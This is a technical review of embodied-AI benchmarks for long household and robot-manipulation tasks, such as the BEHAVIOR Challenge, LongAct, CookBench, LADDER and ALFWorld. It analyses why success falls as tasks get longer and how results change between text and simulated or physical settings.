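An average over 100 tasks can hide large differences between them. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next entry from the team that won in 2025. The team's learned policy scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on 8.

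These tests are also expensive. Running ten episodes of each task took Larchenko and colleagues about 20 hours on eight machines and cost roughly $300. The audit of an ALFWorld agent took under an hour on one graphics processor. Few research groups can afford to test many versions of a system on BEHAVIOR, and both Larchenko's and He's teams say they could not measure the contribution of every component.

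### Winning without reading the instruction

The 2025 winner identifies each task by a code instead of a written instruction. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, started from π0.5, which normally takes a written instruction. They replaced the text with a separate code for each of the 50 tasks, a list of 2,048 numbers that the system learned during training. The software selects the matching code at the start of a task.

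They explain that the challenge "requires very limited generalization", since the same 50 tasks appear in training and testing. Using the task number was a reasonable way to win, because once the system knows it, the sentence describing the task adds no information, much as a label was enough for the eight tasks in RoboEval.

The team kept this design in 2026. For each new task, it started the code as a weighted average of the codes for similar old tasks. The code for freezing fruit, for example, started as a mixture of the codes for freezing pies, clearing food from a table into the fridge, and storing food. The policy improved from 0.260 to 0.371 on the original tasks and scored 0.392 across all 100. The team's submitted score was higher, at 0.446, because GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot on some of the tasks where the policy was weak.

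The 2026 runner-up reads a description of the task but also receives the task's number. He et al. trained 17 sets of additional weights, each for a group of five or six tasks, and the system uses the task number to choose between them. They put tasks that start in the same room into different groups so the system would be less likely to confuse them. The additional weights raised the q-score from 0.434 to 0.494. He et al. don't report a test without the description, so it is unclear how much the system relies on it.

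A high score in the challenge therefore doesn't show that a robot understands requests, because the challenge doesn't test whether the robot can follow a different wording, ask about an unclear request or attempt a chore that is not on the list. The policy from Larchenko and colleagues cannot receive such requests. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) supplies written descriptions of all 100 tasks, so entrants can build systems that read, but the ranking gives them no reason to. BEHAVIOR-1K has another 900 activities, and the organisers could test generalisation by keeping some of them secret until the final evaluation.

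#### What kind of memory the tasks need

The challenge tests whether a policy can remember what it has already done, which LIBERO hardly tests. In one task, the robot picks up a radio, switches it on and puts it back. The camera image looks almost the same when the robot is lifting the radio as when it is putting it down, so a policy that reacts only to the current image can't tell which one it should be doing.

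The 2025 winner deals with this by dividing each task into 5 to 15 stages. The system estimates the current stage from the images, takes a vote over its recent estimates to remove errors, and uses the result to choose its next movement. This lets it track its progress without having to store a full history of the task.

He and colleagues used a similar method and compared it with a much simpler one, in which the software works out the stage from the time elapsed. The clock scored 0.480 and the estimate from images scored 0.494. In both cases, the system could also see images from the previous two seconds. The small difference suggests that on many tasks a rough idea of progress through a familiar routine is enough. A robot tidying an unfamiliar house could not rely on a clock, because it would not know in advance how long each part should take.

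### LongAct's nine-part requests

LongAct has almost the opposite strengths. Its agents need no motor skill, but they have to read a new request, work out what it involves and keep track of it across several rooms.

Zhu and colleagues generated more than 100 house layouts and used GPT-5 to suggest suitable objects for each scenario. Human annotators then combined these into routines for cleaning, work, rest or meals, and a second group checked the results. Each episode has a checklist of where every relevant object should be at the end and whether it should be open, switched on, sliced, cooked or filled.

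The study request described earlier shows why these instructions are difficult. To provide "a mug of writing utensils", the agent has to find a mug, find some pens or pencils, and put them in the mug. To provide the cup of coffee, it has to find and fill a second container. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so the order matters. If it puts the empty mug on the desk first, it has to bring each pen there separately.

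Some requests identify an object by its colour or position, so the agent must find that particular object. Each episode has a detailed and a concise version of the request. The concise version is closer to how people speak and leaves the agent to infer some goals.

#### How well agents and people do

The best agent combines GPT-5 with HoloMind, a framework that Zhu and colleagues built for the benchmark. The table gives results for the detailed requests. Qwen3-VL is a family of open vision-language models.

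| Agent | Goal conditions met | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| People using keyboard and mouse | 92.9% | 66.7% |
| HoloMind with GPT-5 | 59.0% | 16.0% |
| HoloMind with Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.2% | 15.0% |
| HoloMind with Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B alone | 6.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.7% | 0% |

People completed only 66.7% of the tasks, even though they could reread the request at any time. It is fairer to compare the agent's 16% with that figure than with 100%. The gap is still large, and errors in motor control or depth estimation can't explain it, because the benchmark handles both. However, GPT-5 dates from 2025 and Zhu and colleagues tested no newer OpenAI model, so the best current models may do considerably better.

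The GPT-5 agent also walked and turned about five times as much as people did, but handled objects less than half as often. Zhu and colleagues count each 25 centimetres of movement, each 30-degree turn and each action on an object as one step. People needed about 376 steps to get around and 57 to handle objects, while the agent used 1,982 steps to get around and 25 to handle objects.

#### What happens when part of the agent is missing

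HoloMind has several parts, most of which use the same vision-language model. A high-level planner divides the request into goals and records which goals depend on others. A low-level planner turns each goal into smaller steps. An executor carries out the steps using a library of functions for walking and handling objects. One memory stores a map of the home with pictures of the objects, and another stores past actions and lessons. A critic monitors the other parts and can signal them to continue, adjust or make a new plan.

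Zhu and colleagues removed one part at a time from the Qwen3-VL-32B version.

| Version | Goal conditions met | Tasks fully completed | Steps handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete agent | 51.2% | 15.0% | 29 |
| Without the high-level planner | 32.6% | 12.2% | 25 |
| Without the memory of past actions | 51.3% | 17.7% | 36 |
| Without the critic | 29.2% | 6.5% | 222 |

The critic made the biggest difference. Without it, the agent handled objects nearly eight times as often and achieved much less, which suggests that it kept repeating actions that didn't work. In one episode, the agent failed to slice bread, and the critic inferred that the bread first had to be on a surface. ALFRED and LongAct both allow this kind of repair, but a nine-part task has many more points where an agent might need it.

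Removing the memory of past actions had no clear effect on success, though the agent took more steps. Full-task success rose slightly, but this is probably noise. The published percentages fit a test of 107 episodes, in which case the difference is only three tasks. The agent still had its map of the home, so the result doesn't show that memory is unimportant in LongAct.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues started with the 8B model in every part and replaced it with the 32B model in one part at a time. Using the 32B model as the low-level planner raised the share of conditions met from 24.5% to 42.8%, while using it as the high-level planner raised the share only to 26.3%. The smaller model could apparently divide a request into goals almost as well as the larger one, but had more trouble turning a goal like "bring a cup of coffee" into steps that worked in a particular kitchen.

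Qwen3-VL-32B met 6.1% of the conditions on its own and 51.2% with HoloMind, so a LongAct score measures the whole agent, not just the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agent's structure matters more than the model's size. Their results support a large benefit from the structure, but HoloMind adds planning, memory, checking and ready-made functions all at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

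#### Where the agent still fails

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of 301 failed checklist items. It attributed 46.3% to execution, 27.7% to planning and 26.0% to perception or memory. Execution errors include stopping in the wrong place and using the wrong action on an object, so agents can still have trouble acting in a physical space when they don't have to handle motor control. Perfect object outlines didn't prevent memory errors either, because an outline labelled "book" doesn't identify which of three books the person wants.

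The agents did substantially worse on the concise requests. They tended to change a plan only after something had gone wrong, when it would often have been better to look around first. This habit hurts their performance more on concise requests, which leave more for them to find out.

#### A score for improvement during the task

LongAct also has an *Improvement Rate*, which is meant to show whether an agent gets better as it works. The program divides an episode into k equal parts and measures how quickly the agent gained credit in each part. It then fits a straight line through these k rates, and the slope of the line is a_k. The final value is the average over different numbers of parts:

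I = (a₂ + a₃ + … + aₙ) / (n − 1)

A positive value means that the agent gained credit faster later in the episode, but not necessarily that it learned. An agent that explores for the first half and moves objects in the second gets a high value, while one that works quickly and steadily from the start gets a value near zero. The measure is also a poor guide to capability, since people scored 1.78 and the GPT-5 agent 1.70, although people completed four times as many tasks.

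### CookBench's detailed kitchen

LongAct treats slicing as a single action with a single result. CookBench, by Cai and colleagues, requires much more detail. It uses the game *Cooking Simulator*, and its tasks average about 120 high-level steps. The agent has about 35 kinds of action, including cutting, stirring, pouring, flipping food, picking it up with tongs and adding time to an appliance. Many actions also need a number, such as how far to move a tool.

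Quantities also matter. The recipe for lemon chicken breasts includes 50 millilitres of olive oil, 5 grams of dried oregano and a 240-gram chicken breast. The agent has to fry the first ingredients for 60 seconds, season the chicken, cut the lemon into 16-gram pieces, bake everything together and serve the dish hot. It can't remove salt it has added or put a cut lemon back together. The game checks the ingredients, techniques and temperature, scores the dish out of 5, and explains mistakes such as a badly cut lemon.

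The benchmark has two stages, which Cai and colleagues tested separately. In the first, a language model reads an order and lists the dishes. The answer counts as correct only if every dish is right and in the right sequence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average, was right on 96% of English orders for one dish and 56% of those for six. Some orders contain changes of mind or describe a dish without naming it, so this stage is a useful test of language understanding, but it involves no cooking.

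#### Cooking with human help

In the second stage, the agent has to prepare the food. Cai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to plan and GPT-4o to interpret the images. They told the agent which dish to make and gave it the recipe, a hand-made database of objects and tools, and a map of the kitchen.

The models still couldn't move around reliably. They got stuck in corners or tried to pick things up from too far away, so a person helped with eight commands, four for moving and four for turning the camera. Across the 131 single-dish recipes, the models' average score for each cuisine was between 0.32 and 0.75 out of 5. Two volunteers who played the game scored 5 on every dish.

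For a lemon tart, GPT-4.1 wrote a sensible list of steps, from baking the tart to blending coconut milk with honey and sugar and adding pieces of fruit. With a person correcting its movements, the agent collected the tart and a lemon, but it later got stuck repeating plans, and the researchers stopped it. The game gave the unfinished dish 2 out of 5.

These scores measure two models and a person working together, so we can't tell from them how well the models would cook alone. The scores also depend on how readily the person stepped in, and Cai and colleagues don't report the number of corrections. Since the help should have made the task easier, the low scores are fairly good evidence that this system could not cook unaided. But they don't show whether it failed mainly because it lost track of the recipe, chose poor cutting positions or misread the images.

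The study also provides little evidence about the most distinctive part of CookBench, its 4,446 tasks with several dishes. In these tasks, a good cook would chop vegetables for one dish while another was in the oven, but Cai and colleagues report cooking scores only for single dishes. They describe the work as a feasibility study, and the results do show that the kitchen and automatic scoring work and that people can complete the recipes. Newer models have since surpassed the ones they used, so we don't yet know how a current agent would do without help.

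## Why does success fall as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives a system more chances to fail, so part of the fall in success would occur even if the risk at each one stayed the same. Success rates for many robot policies fall much further, because the middle of a long task puts them in situations that their training didn't cover. For the strongest system tested in 2026, the fall is only about as large as expected from the extra chances alone. Comparing the actual fall with the expected one requires a unit of task length that counts the chances to fail, and published step counts often don't.

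### What to count

ALFRED's tasks average 50 discrete actions. Cai and colleagues list about 12 steps for the same tasks, but they count high-level steps, so a whole walk to the fridge presumably counts as one.

The gap is much wider for BEHAVIOR-1K. Zhu and colleagues list 150 steps for it, but the human demonstrations behind that figure averaged about 11,900 control steps, so each of the 150 must be a much larger unit than a motor command. In *Foresight*, a study of how to detect failures during long tasks, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted simulator steps instead. Successful runs averaged 253 steps on LIBERO-Long, 1,484 on four longer tasks that they built in ManiSkill, such as stacking six cubes, and 8,557 on four BEHAVIOR-1K tasks.

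Control steps measure task length precisely, but the count depends on the robot. *LADDER*, a benchmark for robot arms, allows one robot 100 steps to move an object and another robot 900. The first receives 5 commands a second for up to 20 seconds, while the second receives 15 a second for up to a minute.

The count also depends on how fast the system works. He and colleagues compared times on 60 BEHAVIOR tasks. People took 313 seconds on average, while the robot's successful runs took 275 seconds, or 211 with an algorithm that speeds up its planned movements.

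| Unit | Question it suits |
|---|---|
| Control steps | How long must the policy keep producing motor commands? |
| Seconds | How long would a person wait? |
| Discrete actions | How efficiently does the agent walk, search and handle objects? |
| Subgoals | How many separate things must go right? |

To explain why success falls, task length should be measured in subgoals. By that measure, some "long" benchmarks are short. *LADDER* counts 1.6 subgoals per task in LIBERO-Long and only one in CALVIN, because CALVIN issues its five instructions separately. These counts depend on how a subgoal is defined. They include only object placements, so turning on a stove adds nothing.

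### A simple model

Suppose a task has n subgoals, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happens to the others. The chance of completing the whole task is then

P(success) = pⁿ

A robot that completes 95% of single subgoals would finish 77% of five-subgoal tasks and 60% of ten-subgoal tasks. To finish half of ten-subgoal tasks, a robot would need to complete about 93% of single subgoals.

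The model assumes that all subgoals are equally hard and that none affects another. Neither is quite true of housework, but the formula is a useful baseline. If a system does much worse than this baseline, something about the longer task is making each subgoal harder.

A system can also exceed the formula's prediction without any special skill. Suppose half the scenes are easy, with p = 1, and half are harder, with p = 0.8. The average success rate on single subgoals is 90%, so the formula predicts 59% for five subgoals. The true average is 66%, because the success rate in the easy scenes stays at 100% however many subgoals there are.

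### LADDER's test

Most benchmarks can't test this model, because their longer tasks also use different rooms, objects or skills. *LADDER*, published in October 2026, varies task length and keeps most other things fixed. It has 145 tasks in three simulated suites, with 1 to 10 subgoals each, and ran every system for 2,024 episodes. Each subgoal is to pick up one object and place it somewhere.

Of the 145 tasks, 138 belong to a series set in a single scene. Each longer task in a series keeps the earlier subgoals and adds more, up to ten objects. For example, the first task might be "put the carrot on the plate", and the next "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". The objects stay the same size, and the researchers checked with scripted policies that every layout is solvable.

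There are eight kinds of task. Some require moving everything to one place, while others require sorting objects between two containers, following a fixed order, or moving an object to one place and then to another.

The learned policies had never trained on these tasks or scenes. One is a public version of π0.5 and the other is a similar model for a smaller arm. The table covers five of the ten systems:

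- *Policy alone* receives the whole instruction and moves the arm.
- *Planner with checks* uses a VLM to split the instruction into subgoals. The policy receives one at a time, and the VLM looks at the result and orders a retry if the subgoal isn't done.
- *Perfect planner* works the same way, but the simulator supplies the correct subgoals and says when each is complete.
- *PSP-Agent* has no learned policy. A VLM calls ready-made movements such as "pick and place".
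- *GPT-Policy* also has no learned policy. GPT-6 Astra looks at the scene and chooses one small command at a time, such as moving the hand to a point.

Each cell gives the success rate in per cent for the three suites combined. The figure in brackets is the rate the formula predicts from that system's success rate on one subgoal. The paper does not include this comparison.

| System | 1 subgoal | 2 subgoals | 5 subgoals | 10 subgoals |
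|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 85.4 | 26.9 (73) | 0.0 (45) | 1.5 (21) |
| Planner with checks | 80.2 | 58.4 (64) | 8.3 (33) | 2.9 (11) |
| Perfect planner | 80.2 | 64.7 (64) | 11.1 (33) | 2.9 (11) |
| PSP-Agent | 80.2 | 71.5 (64) | 27.3 (33) | 8.1 (11) |
| GPT-Policy | 89.6 | 86.4 (80) | 51.9 (58) | 39.0 (33) |

The formula predicts far too high a success rate for the policy alone, and chance can't explain the gap. The policy's one-subgoal success rate was measured over 96 episodes, so its true rate could be as low as 77%. Even then, the formula would predict 59% success at two subgoals, more than twice the actual result.

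A different mix of tasks can't explain the drop either. All the one-subgoal tasks send an object to a single destination, while the longer ones include harder kinds, so the combined figures mix the effects of length and task type. But the largest suite has enough single-destination tasks to examine separately. On those tasks, the policy succeeded in 43 of 48 one-subgoal episodes and only about 3 of 432 longer ones, though the formula would predict success in more than half of the longer ones.

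Longer tasks also involve more objects on the table, and on the larger robot the time allowed falls from 60 seconds for a single subgoal to 33 seconds per subgoal in a ten-part task. Both changes could lower scores somewhat, but GPT-Policy stayed close to the formula under the same conditions.

Three of the systems have the same 80.2% success rate on tasks with one subgoal, but their success rates on tasks with five subgoals range from 8.3% to 27.3%. A test made up of single placements would give all three the same score.

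### Why policies fall below the formula

#### Unfamiliar instructions

The policies learned from demonstrations of short tasks, mostly with one object. An instruction that names two objects is new to them, even when they can handle each object separately.

On tasks with two subgoals, the policy alone succeeded in 26.9% of episodes. Success rose to 49.2% when another system split the instruction and gave the same policy one subgoal at a time, switching on a fixed timer without any checks. Switching when the gripper opened after a grasp raised it to 54.9%, and adding visual checks and retries raised it to 58.4%. With perfect information, success reached 64.7%, as the formula predicts. So with two subgoals, nearly all the excess loss disappears once the policy gets familiar instructions at the right moments.

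Instructions such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate" are the clearest case. The policy alone completed 0.6% of these tasks, but it completed 31.0% with the timer and a VLM that turned each request into plain commands.

Better instructions don't solve the problem at five subgoals, where even the perfect planner reaches only a third of the predicted rate.

#### Unfamiliar starting states

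A robot can finish one step correctly and still be badly placed for the next. It may stop where a can is visible but out of reach, or open a door and lose sight of the object it needs. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a *semantic handoff failure*.

One study trained versions of π0.5 on separate skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door, using segments of the BEHAVIOR-1K demonstrations. In the first test, the simulator restored the exact moment when a person had begun the skill. In the second, the robot attempted a whole task, so each skill started from wherever the previous one had left the robot. A vision-language model checked progress every 200 control steps and could trigger a retry or a new plan.

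Starting from the restored moments, the robot picked up an object in 28 of 29 trials, placed one on a surface in 6 of 6, opened a door in 7 of 7 and moved to an object in 27 of 35. Its success rate across all the skills tested this way was 87%. When it used the same skills in whole tasks, it almost never reached the goal. Across ten tasks with three attempts each, it completed only 19.5% of the expected steps on average.

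Under the simple model, an 87% success rate would produce much more progress than that, averaging about 45% if every run had ended at its first failure. The comparison is rough because the samples are small and the whole-task score gives no credit for a valid plan that differs from the reference. But the gap is large, and the estimate ignores the retries the robot was allowed.

Rui and colleagues also tried a stricter check that required the target to be within arm's reach before the next skill began. The check found 12 more cases in which the robot wasn't ready and led to 25 more attempts to move closer. It rescued one task, turning on a radio. Most failures remained because the policy usually couldn't get into a good position from where it started, a problem that a better check can detect but not fix. The researchers suggest training on the untidy states that occur in the middle of real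 attempts, since clean demonstrations contain few of them.

#### Views that look alike

As the radio task in the BEHAVIOR Challenge showed, the same image can call for different actions at different stages of a task. It can also indicate success at one stage and failure at another. *Foresight* gives the example of an object resting on a table. This is normal before a grasp, but after the robot has tried to lift the object, it means the grasp failed. After the robot has put the object down, it means success. A short task contains few such repeats, while in a long one the robot can see almost the same view many times.

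He and colleagues showed that their policy uses its estimate of the current stage. They took 2,000 moments from a gift-basket assembly task, kept the images fixed and changed only the stage number. The predicted movements then strayed from the demonstrated ones by amounts that varied from stage to stage, with the strongest effect at the final stage.

Estimating the task stage more accurately improves success modestly. On 24 tasks, identifying the current skill, such as opening a door, and then looking up the stage at which it usually occurs raised full-task success from 52.5% to 56.3%. The policy wasn't tested without stage information, so the full effect of confusing similar views on success is unknown.

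The main problem in *LADDER* is probably the arm's mistakes, not confusion about which stage a task has reached. Some tasks move a spoon to a cloth, then to a pot, then back to the cloth, so the first and last arrangements look the same. Even with the perfect planner, which always tracks the stage correctly, the arm completed only 4.8% of these tasks. Most of them have six or more subgoals, and the arm usually failed before finishing them all.

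#### Retries that stall

Retries ought to help a great deal. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, and further attempts are independent, the chance of success within r attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ʳ

If each attempt had an independent probability q = 0.5 of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But a policy that misses a carrot and tries again from nearly the same position tends to repeat the mistake, so the attempts aren't independent.

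Extra time would help little in *LADDER*. Half of the learned policies' failed episodes completed no further subgoals after the first 28% of the time limit, and their successful episodes usually finished before the halfway point. The planner with checks had completed 42.1% of all subgoals by the halfway point and only 49.5% by the end. In many failed episodes, the arm moved about aimlessly while trying to reach its target.

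Getting stuck on one subgoal also keeps an agent from attempting later ones. In the largest suite, the planner with checks never started 21% of its subgoals, some of which might have been easy, because it was still retrying earlier ones. PSP-Agent avoids this by giving up on an object after two failed attempts, trying the others, and then making a new plan.

#### Finished work that comes undone

An object that is already in place has to stay there while the robot handles everything else. The arm can knock it off the plate or pick it up again by mistake. On the larger robot, the planner with checks completed and then lost 8% of all its subgoals, more than half of them because the policy picked the object up again.

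This risk grows faster than the number of objects. If each new placement has a 1% chance of disturbing each object already in place, a task with two objects has one possible disturbance, and a task with ten has 45. The probability of avoiding all 45 is 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%, so a robot that placed each object correctly would still fail more than a third of ten-object tasks.

### Is planning or movement the main problem?

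For the learned policies in *LADDER*, movement is a larger problem than planning or checking. The perfect planner makes no planning errors and has access to the state of every subgoal, but it completed only 29.6% of all tasks. The planner with checks, which relies on a VLM, completed 25.0%, so perfect planning and checking would add less than five points.

The researchers also tested VLMs on planning and perception separately, using still images. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the best score at splitting an instruction into the correct subgoals, with 93.1%. The best score for *state tracking*, or identifying which subgoals are complete in an image, was 70.8%, from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

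State tracking looks much weaker than planning, partly because an image counts as correct only if the model is right about every subgoal in it. The average LADDER task has 4.7 subgoals, so a score of 70.8% corresponds to about 93% accuracy per question if the errors are independent. Even at that accuracy, a robot that checks its work many times will often run into errors.

The checks were less complete in live use. Over 23,145 checks, 88.6% of the "done" verdicts were correct, but the VLM recognised only 61.8% of the subgoals that were complete, so the robot spent time repeating finished work. The planner with checks still lost only 3.4% of its subgoals by moving on too early, compared with between 33% and 43% for systems without checks.

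GPT-Policy completed 62.0% of all tasks, more than twice the perfect planner's rate. GPT-6 Astra scored only 53.2% on state tracking but had the best score, 85.4%, for naming a valid next subgoal. Naming the next subgoal is probably the more relevant skill here, because GPT-Policy receives a new image before each command and never needs a complete list of what is finished.

GPT-Policy achieved its success with true depth from the simulator, so it didn't have to estimate distances as a robot with an ordinary camera would. It also cost about $4 per episode, compared with 13 cents for PSP-Agent. Most of its unfinished subgoals still failed because of physical problems, chiefly failure to reach the object.

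### What a step count leaves out

If length alone determined difficulty, tasks with the same number of steps would have similar success rates. The table lets us test this on ten BEHAVIOR-1K tasks. The step counts and progress scores come from Rui and colleagues, and the success rates, averaged over 30 episodes per task, come from He and colleagues.

| Task | Steps in the reference plan | Progress with chained skills | Full-task success, He and colleagues |
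|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on radio | 4 | 50% | 67% |
| Make microwave popcorn | 8 | 46% | 97% |
| Move boxes to storage | 10 | 30% | 93% |
| Pick up trash | 12 | 22% | 100% |
| Set mousetraps | 12 | 8% | 83% |
| Hide Easter eggs | 12 | 0% | 17% |
| Bring in wood | 13 | 10% | 87% |
| Cook hot dogs | 13 | 10% | 87% |
| Put shoes on rack | 14 | 12% | 67% |
| Freeze pies | 26 | 6% | 10% |

Progress with chained skills falls fairly steadily as plans get longer. The other system shows no such pattern until the longest task. It completed every attempt at the 12-step trash pickup task but failed a third of its attempts at the four-step radio task. Its results on the three 12-step tasks range from 17% to 100%.

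Success therefore doesn't have to fall steeply as tasks get longer. He and colleagues trained their policy on whole demonstrations, which include the transitions between steps, and this may be why it handles those transitions better. Their model also had much more training and differs in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

At least three other properties make a task hard, and a step count captures none of them.

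**Dependency** is how much one step relies on another. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of completing each subgoal it attempts, and two tasks have ten subgoals each. In the first, the robot puts ten objects on a shelf in any order. In the second, each step needs the one before it, as when a cook must open a packet before heating its contents. The robot finishes each task 35% of the time, but its average partial score is 90% of the subgoals in the first and only 59% in the second, because one failure blocks every later step.

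When a task requires a set order, an agent can also fail by doing the steps out of order. In *LADDER*'s ordered tasks, 32.3% of failed episodes had every object in the right place but broke the order rule.

**Memory** is how much the agent must remember about things it can no longer see. Moving ten visible objects into a bin takes little memory, since whatever remains on the table still needs moving. Handling two books in different rooms can require more. Zhu and colleagues describe a LongAct episode in which an agent put the first book in the wrong place and didn't notice. The mistake caused trouble only when the agent went to fetch the second book, and by then it couldn't recover.

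**Branching** is how many choices the agent has at each point and how many of them still lead to the goal. Ten objects that can go into a bin in any order allow more than 3.6 million successful sequences, so almost any choice is fine. A cook preparing several dishes has to decide what to start first and which pan to use, and Cai and colleagues point out that the problem changes if the orders arrive one at a time. Some mistakes, such as adding too much salt, can't be undone, so retrying doesn't help.

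## What changes when the same task is tested at another level of abstraction?

Success usually falls, often by half or more, when the agent has to do steps that the benchmark previously handled for it. The ranking of systems and tasks can change too. A plan that works in text may be impossible for a robot to carry out, so a high planning score is weak evidence that a robot could do the task. A low motor score is equally weak evidence that a model can't plan. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a general-purpose model far outscored a trained motor policy on 14 selected tasks once it had tools for measuring positions and moving the robot.

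### When can a robot carry out an abstract plan?

An abstraction is a map f from detailed states of the world to coarser ones. The detailed state s of a kitchen includes the size, weight and exact position of every object, while f(s) might include only that the agent is holding a pot and that the microwave is open. Many detailed states share this coarse state because f drops the pot's size. Actions also become coarser, so "put pot in microwave" stands for every sequence of motor commands that begins with the pot in the hand and ends with it in the microwave.

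An abstract plan is a list of coarse actions that leads from f(s₀), the coarse version of the starting state, to the goal. To *refine* the plan is to find detailed actions that pass through matching states in the same order. In 1991, the planning researchers Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang named the ideal case the *downward refinement property*. An abstraction has this property if, whenever the detailed problem has a solution, every abstract plan that reaches the goal can be refined. A planner can then choose an abstract plan first and fill in the details later without having to change the plan.

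In ALFWorld, a plan that works in the text game can fail in the 3D simulator, because the text game lets a player put a large pot into a small microwave and the simulator doesn't. Suppose a kitchen contains a large pot and a small one, and the goal is to put a pot in the microwave. An agent that chooses the large pot succeeds in the text game, but in the simulator it succeeds only if it notices that the large pot didn't go in and tries the small one.

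Even when a workable detailed version exists, the robot still has to find it and carry it out. For an agent that makes one plan and keeps to it,

P(success) = P(the plan reaches the abstract goal) × P(the agent carries it out, given such a plan)

A text-planning benchmark scores a plan as if it were certain to be carried out. When an agent must execute the same plan through motor control, impossible steps, unrecognised objects and failed grasps all make success less likely.

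An agent that revises its plan can do better than this formula suggests. *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that continually revises its plan. A VLM takes the current image, lists the remaining subtasks and predicts the path the robot's hand should take. A motor policy receives the image with this path drawn on it and follows the path. If the hand fails to pick up a cup, the cup is still on the table in the next image, so the subtask stays on the list. The drawn path also supplies spatial detail that a phrase like "pick up the cup" leaves out.

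### One agent in text and in the simulator

Shridhar and colleagues measured how much an agent's success drops between levels. Their agent, BUTLER, learned to choose commands only in ALFWorld's text game. For the visual simulator, they added an object detector that turns each image into a sentence such as "On table 1, you see a mug 1", and a controller that turns each text command into ALFRED's ready-made actions. The table shows BUTLER's results in rooms it had not seen in training.

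| Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Text game | 35% |
| Visual simulator with perfect perception and teleporting | 26% |
| Visual simulator with the learned object detector and a route planner | 10% |
| The same, with goals in people's own words | 3% |

The drop from 35% to 26% is the experiment's closest measure of how often plans work only in text. Shridhar and colleagues attribute it partly to physical limits such as the size of the pot. They also mention missed objects and collisions, which perfect perception and teleporting should have prevented, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to physically impossible plans.

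Learned perception reduced success much more, from 26% to 10%, even though BUTLER started each episode with a map of where the furniture was. A robot in an unfamiliar home would have to make that map itself. The last drop is unrelated to embodiment, since only the wording of the goals changed.

Shridhar and colleagues also trained separate agents for each kind of chore. The table gives their success rates in unseen rooms, in per cent.

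| Chore | Text game | Simulator, perfect perception | Simulator, learned perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool an object and put it somewhere | 91 | 27 | 19 |
| Heat an object and put it somewhere | 83 | 60 | 16 |
| Clean an object and put it somewhere | 74 | 41 | 22 |
| Put two objects somewhere | 65 | 29 | 8 |
| Put one object somewhere | 50 | 31 | 24 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 39 | 12 | 0 |

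A chore's difficulty in text is a poor guide to its difficulty in the simulator. Cooling scores highest in text, at 91%, but only 27% in the simulator, even with perfect perception. Moving one object is among the hardest chores in text but has the highest score with learned perception. Each chore has only 17 to 31 test games, so small differences mean little, but cooling's drop is too large to be chance.

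#### Text as a training ground

Abstraction can still help an agent learn. In another experiment, Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent in text, one in the visual simulator and one in a mixture of both, for 50,000 episodes each. They then tested all three in the simulator with perfect perception and teleporting.

| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Training episodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
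| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| Simulator only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Mixture | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

At these speeds, 50,000 episodes take a little over two hours in text and more than fifteen hours in the simulator. The text-trained agent also did better in new rooms than the simulator-trained agent, although it had never acted in the simulator before the test. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that training in text let it learn the chores without constant interruptions from physical failures. The simulator-trained agent did better in familiar rooms, which suggests that it had partly memorised them.

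The speed advantage is clear, but the evidence for better generalisation is weaker. There are 134 unseen tasks, so the 11-point gap amounts to about 15 tasks, and each figure is the agent's best result at any point in training. Results also vary by several points between experiments: with perfect perception, text-trained agents scored 26% in the earlier experiment and 34.3% in this one.

### Planning with and without navigation

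*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for vision-language models. Its benchmark, NativeEmbodied, has 1,085 test items in the simulator that ALFRED uses. The model receives camera images and moves with commands such as "MoveAhead 0.8" or "RotateLeft 30", choosing the distance or angle itself. Picking up, putting down, opening and closing are still ready-made actions.

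The benchmark tests individual skills as well as whole tasks. In the *planning* test, the model can call a function that takes it to an object, so it mainly has to decide what to do and in what order. In the *interaction* test, it must put an object in a given place using the basic movements. The object may be inside a closed cupboard, and the destination may also need opening. In the *search* test, the model must find an object, approach it and centre the camera on it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

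| Model | Planning, navigation supplied | Interaction, basic movements | Search, basic movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5 | 38.3 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 67.9 | 36.3 | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 66.3 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4V | 62.2 | 37.3 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.8 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

The planning and interaction percentages are both consistent with a set of 193 tasks, so the two tests probably use the same tasks. If so, o3 completed 140 with navigation supplied and 74 without it. Part of the drop may come from the step limit, which rises only from 20 for planning to 30 for interaction, even though a model that has to control its own movement uses many more steps.

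The planning score separates strong models from weak ones but doesn't rank the strong ones well. Qwen is worst at both planning and interaction, but GPT-4V is four points below o4-mini in planning and eleven points above it in interaction. The planning score predicts search performance even less well. Claude 4 Opus completed fewer than 5% of the search tasks.

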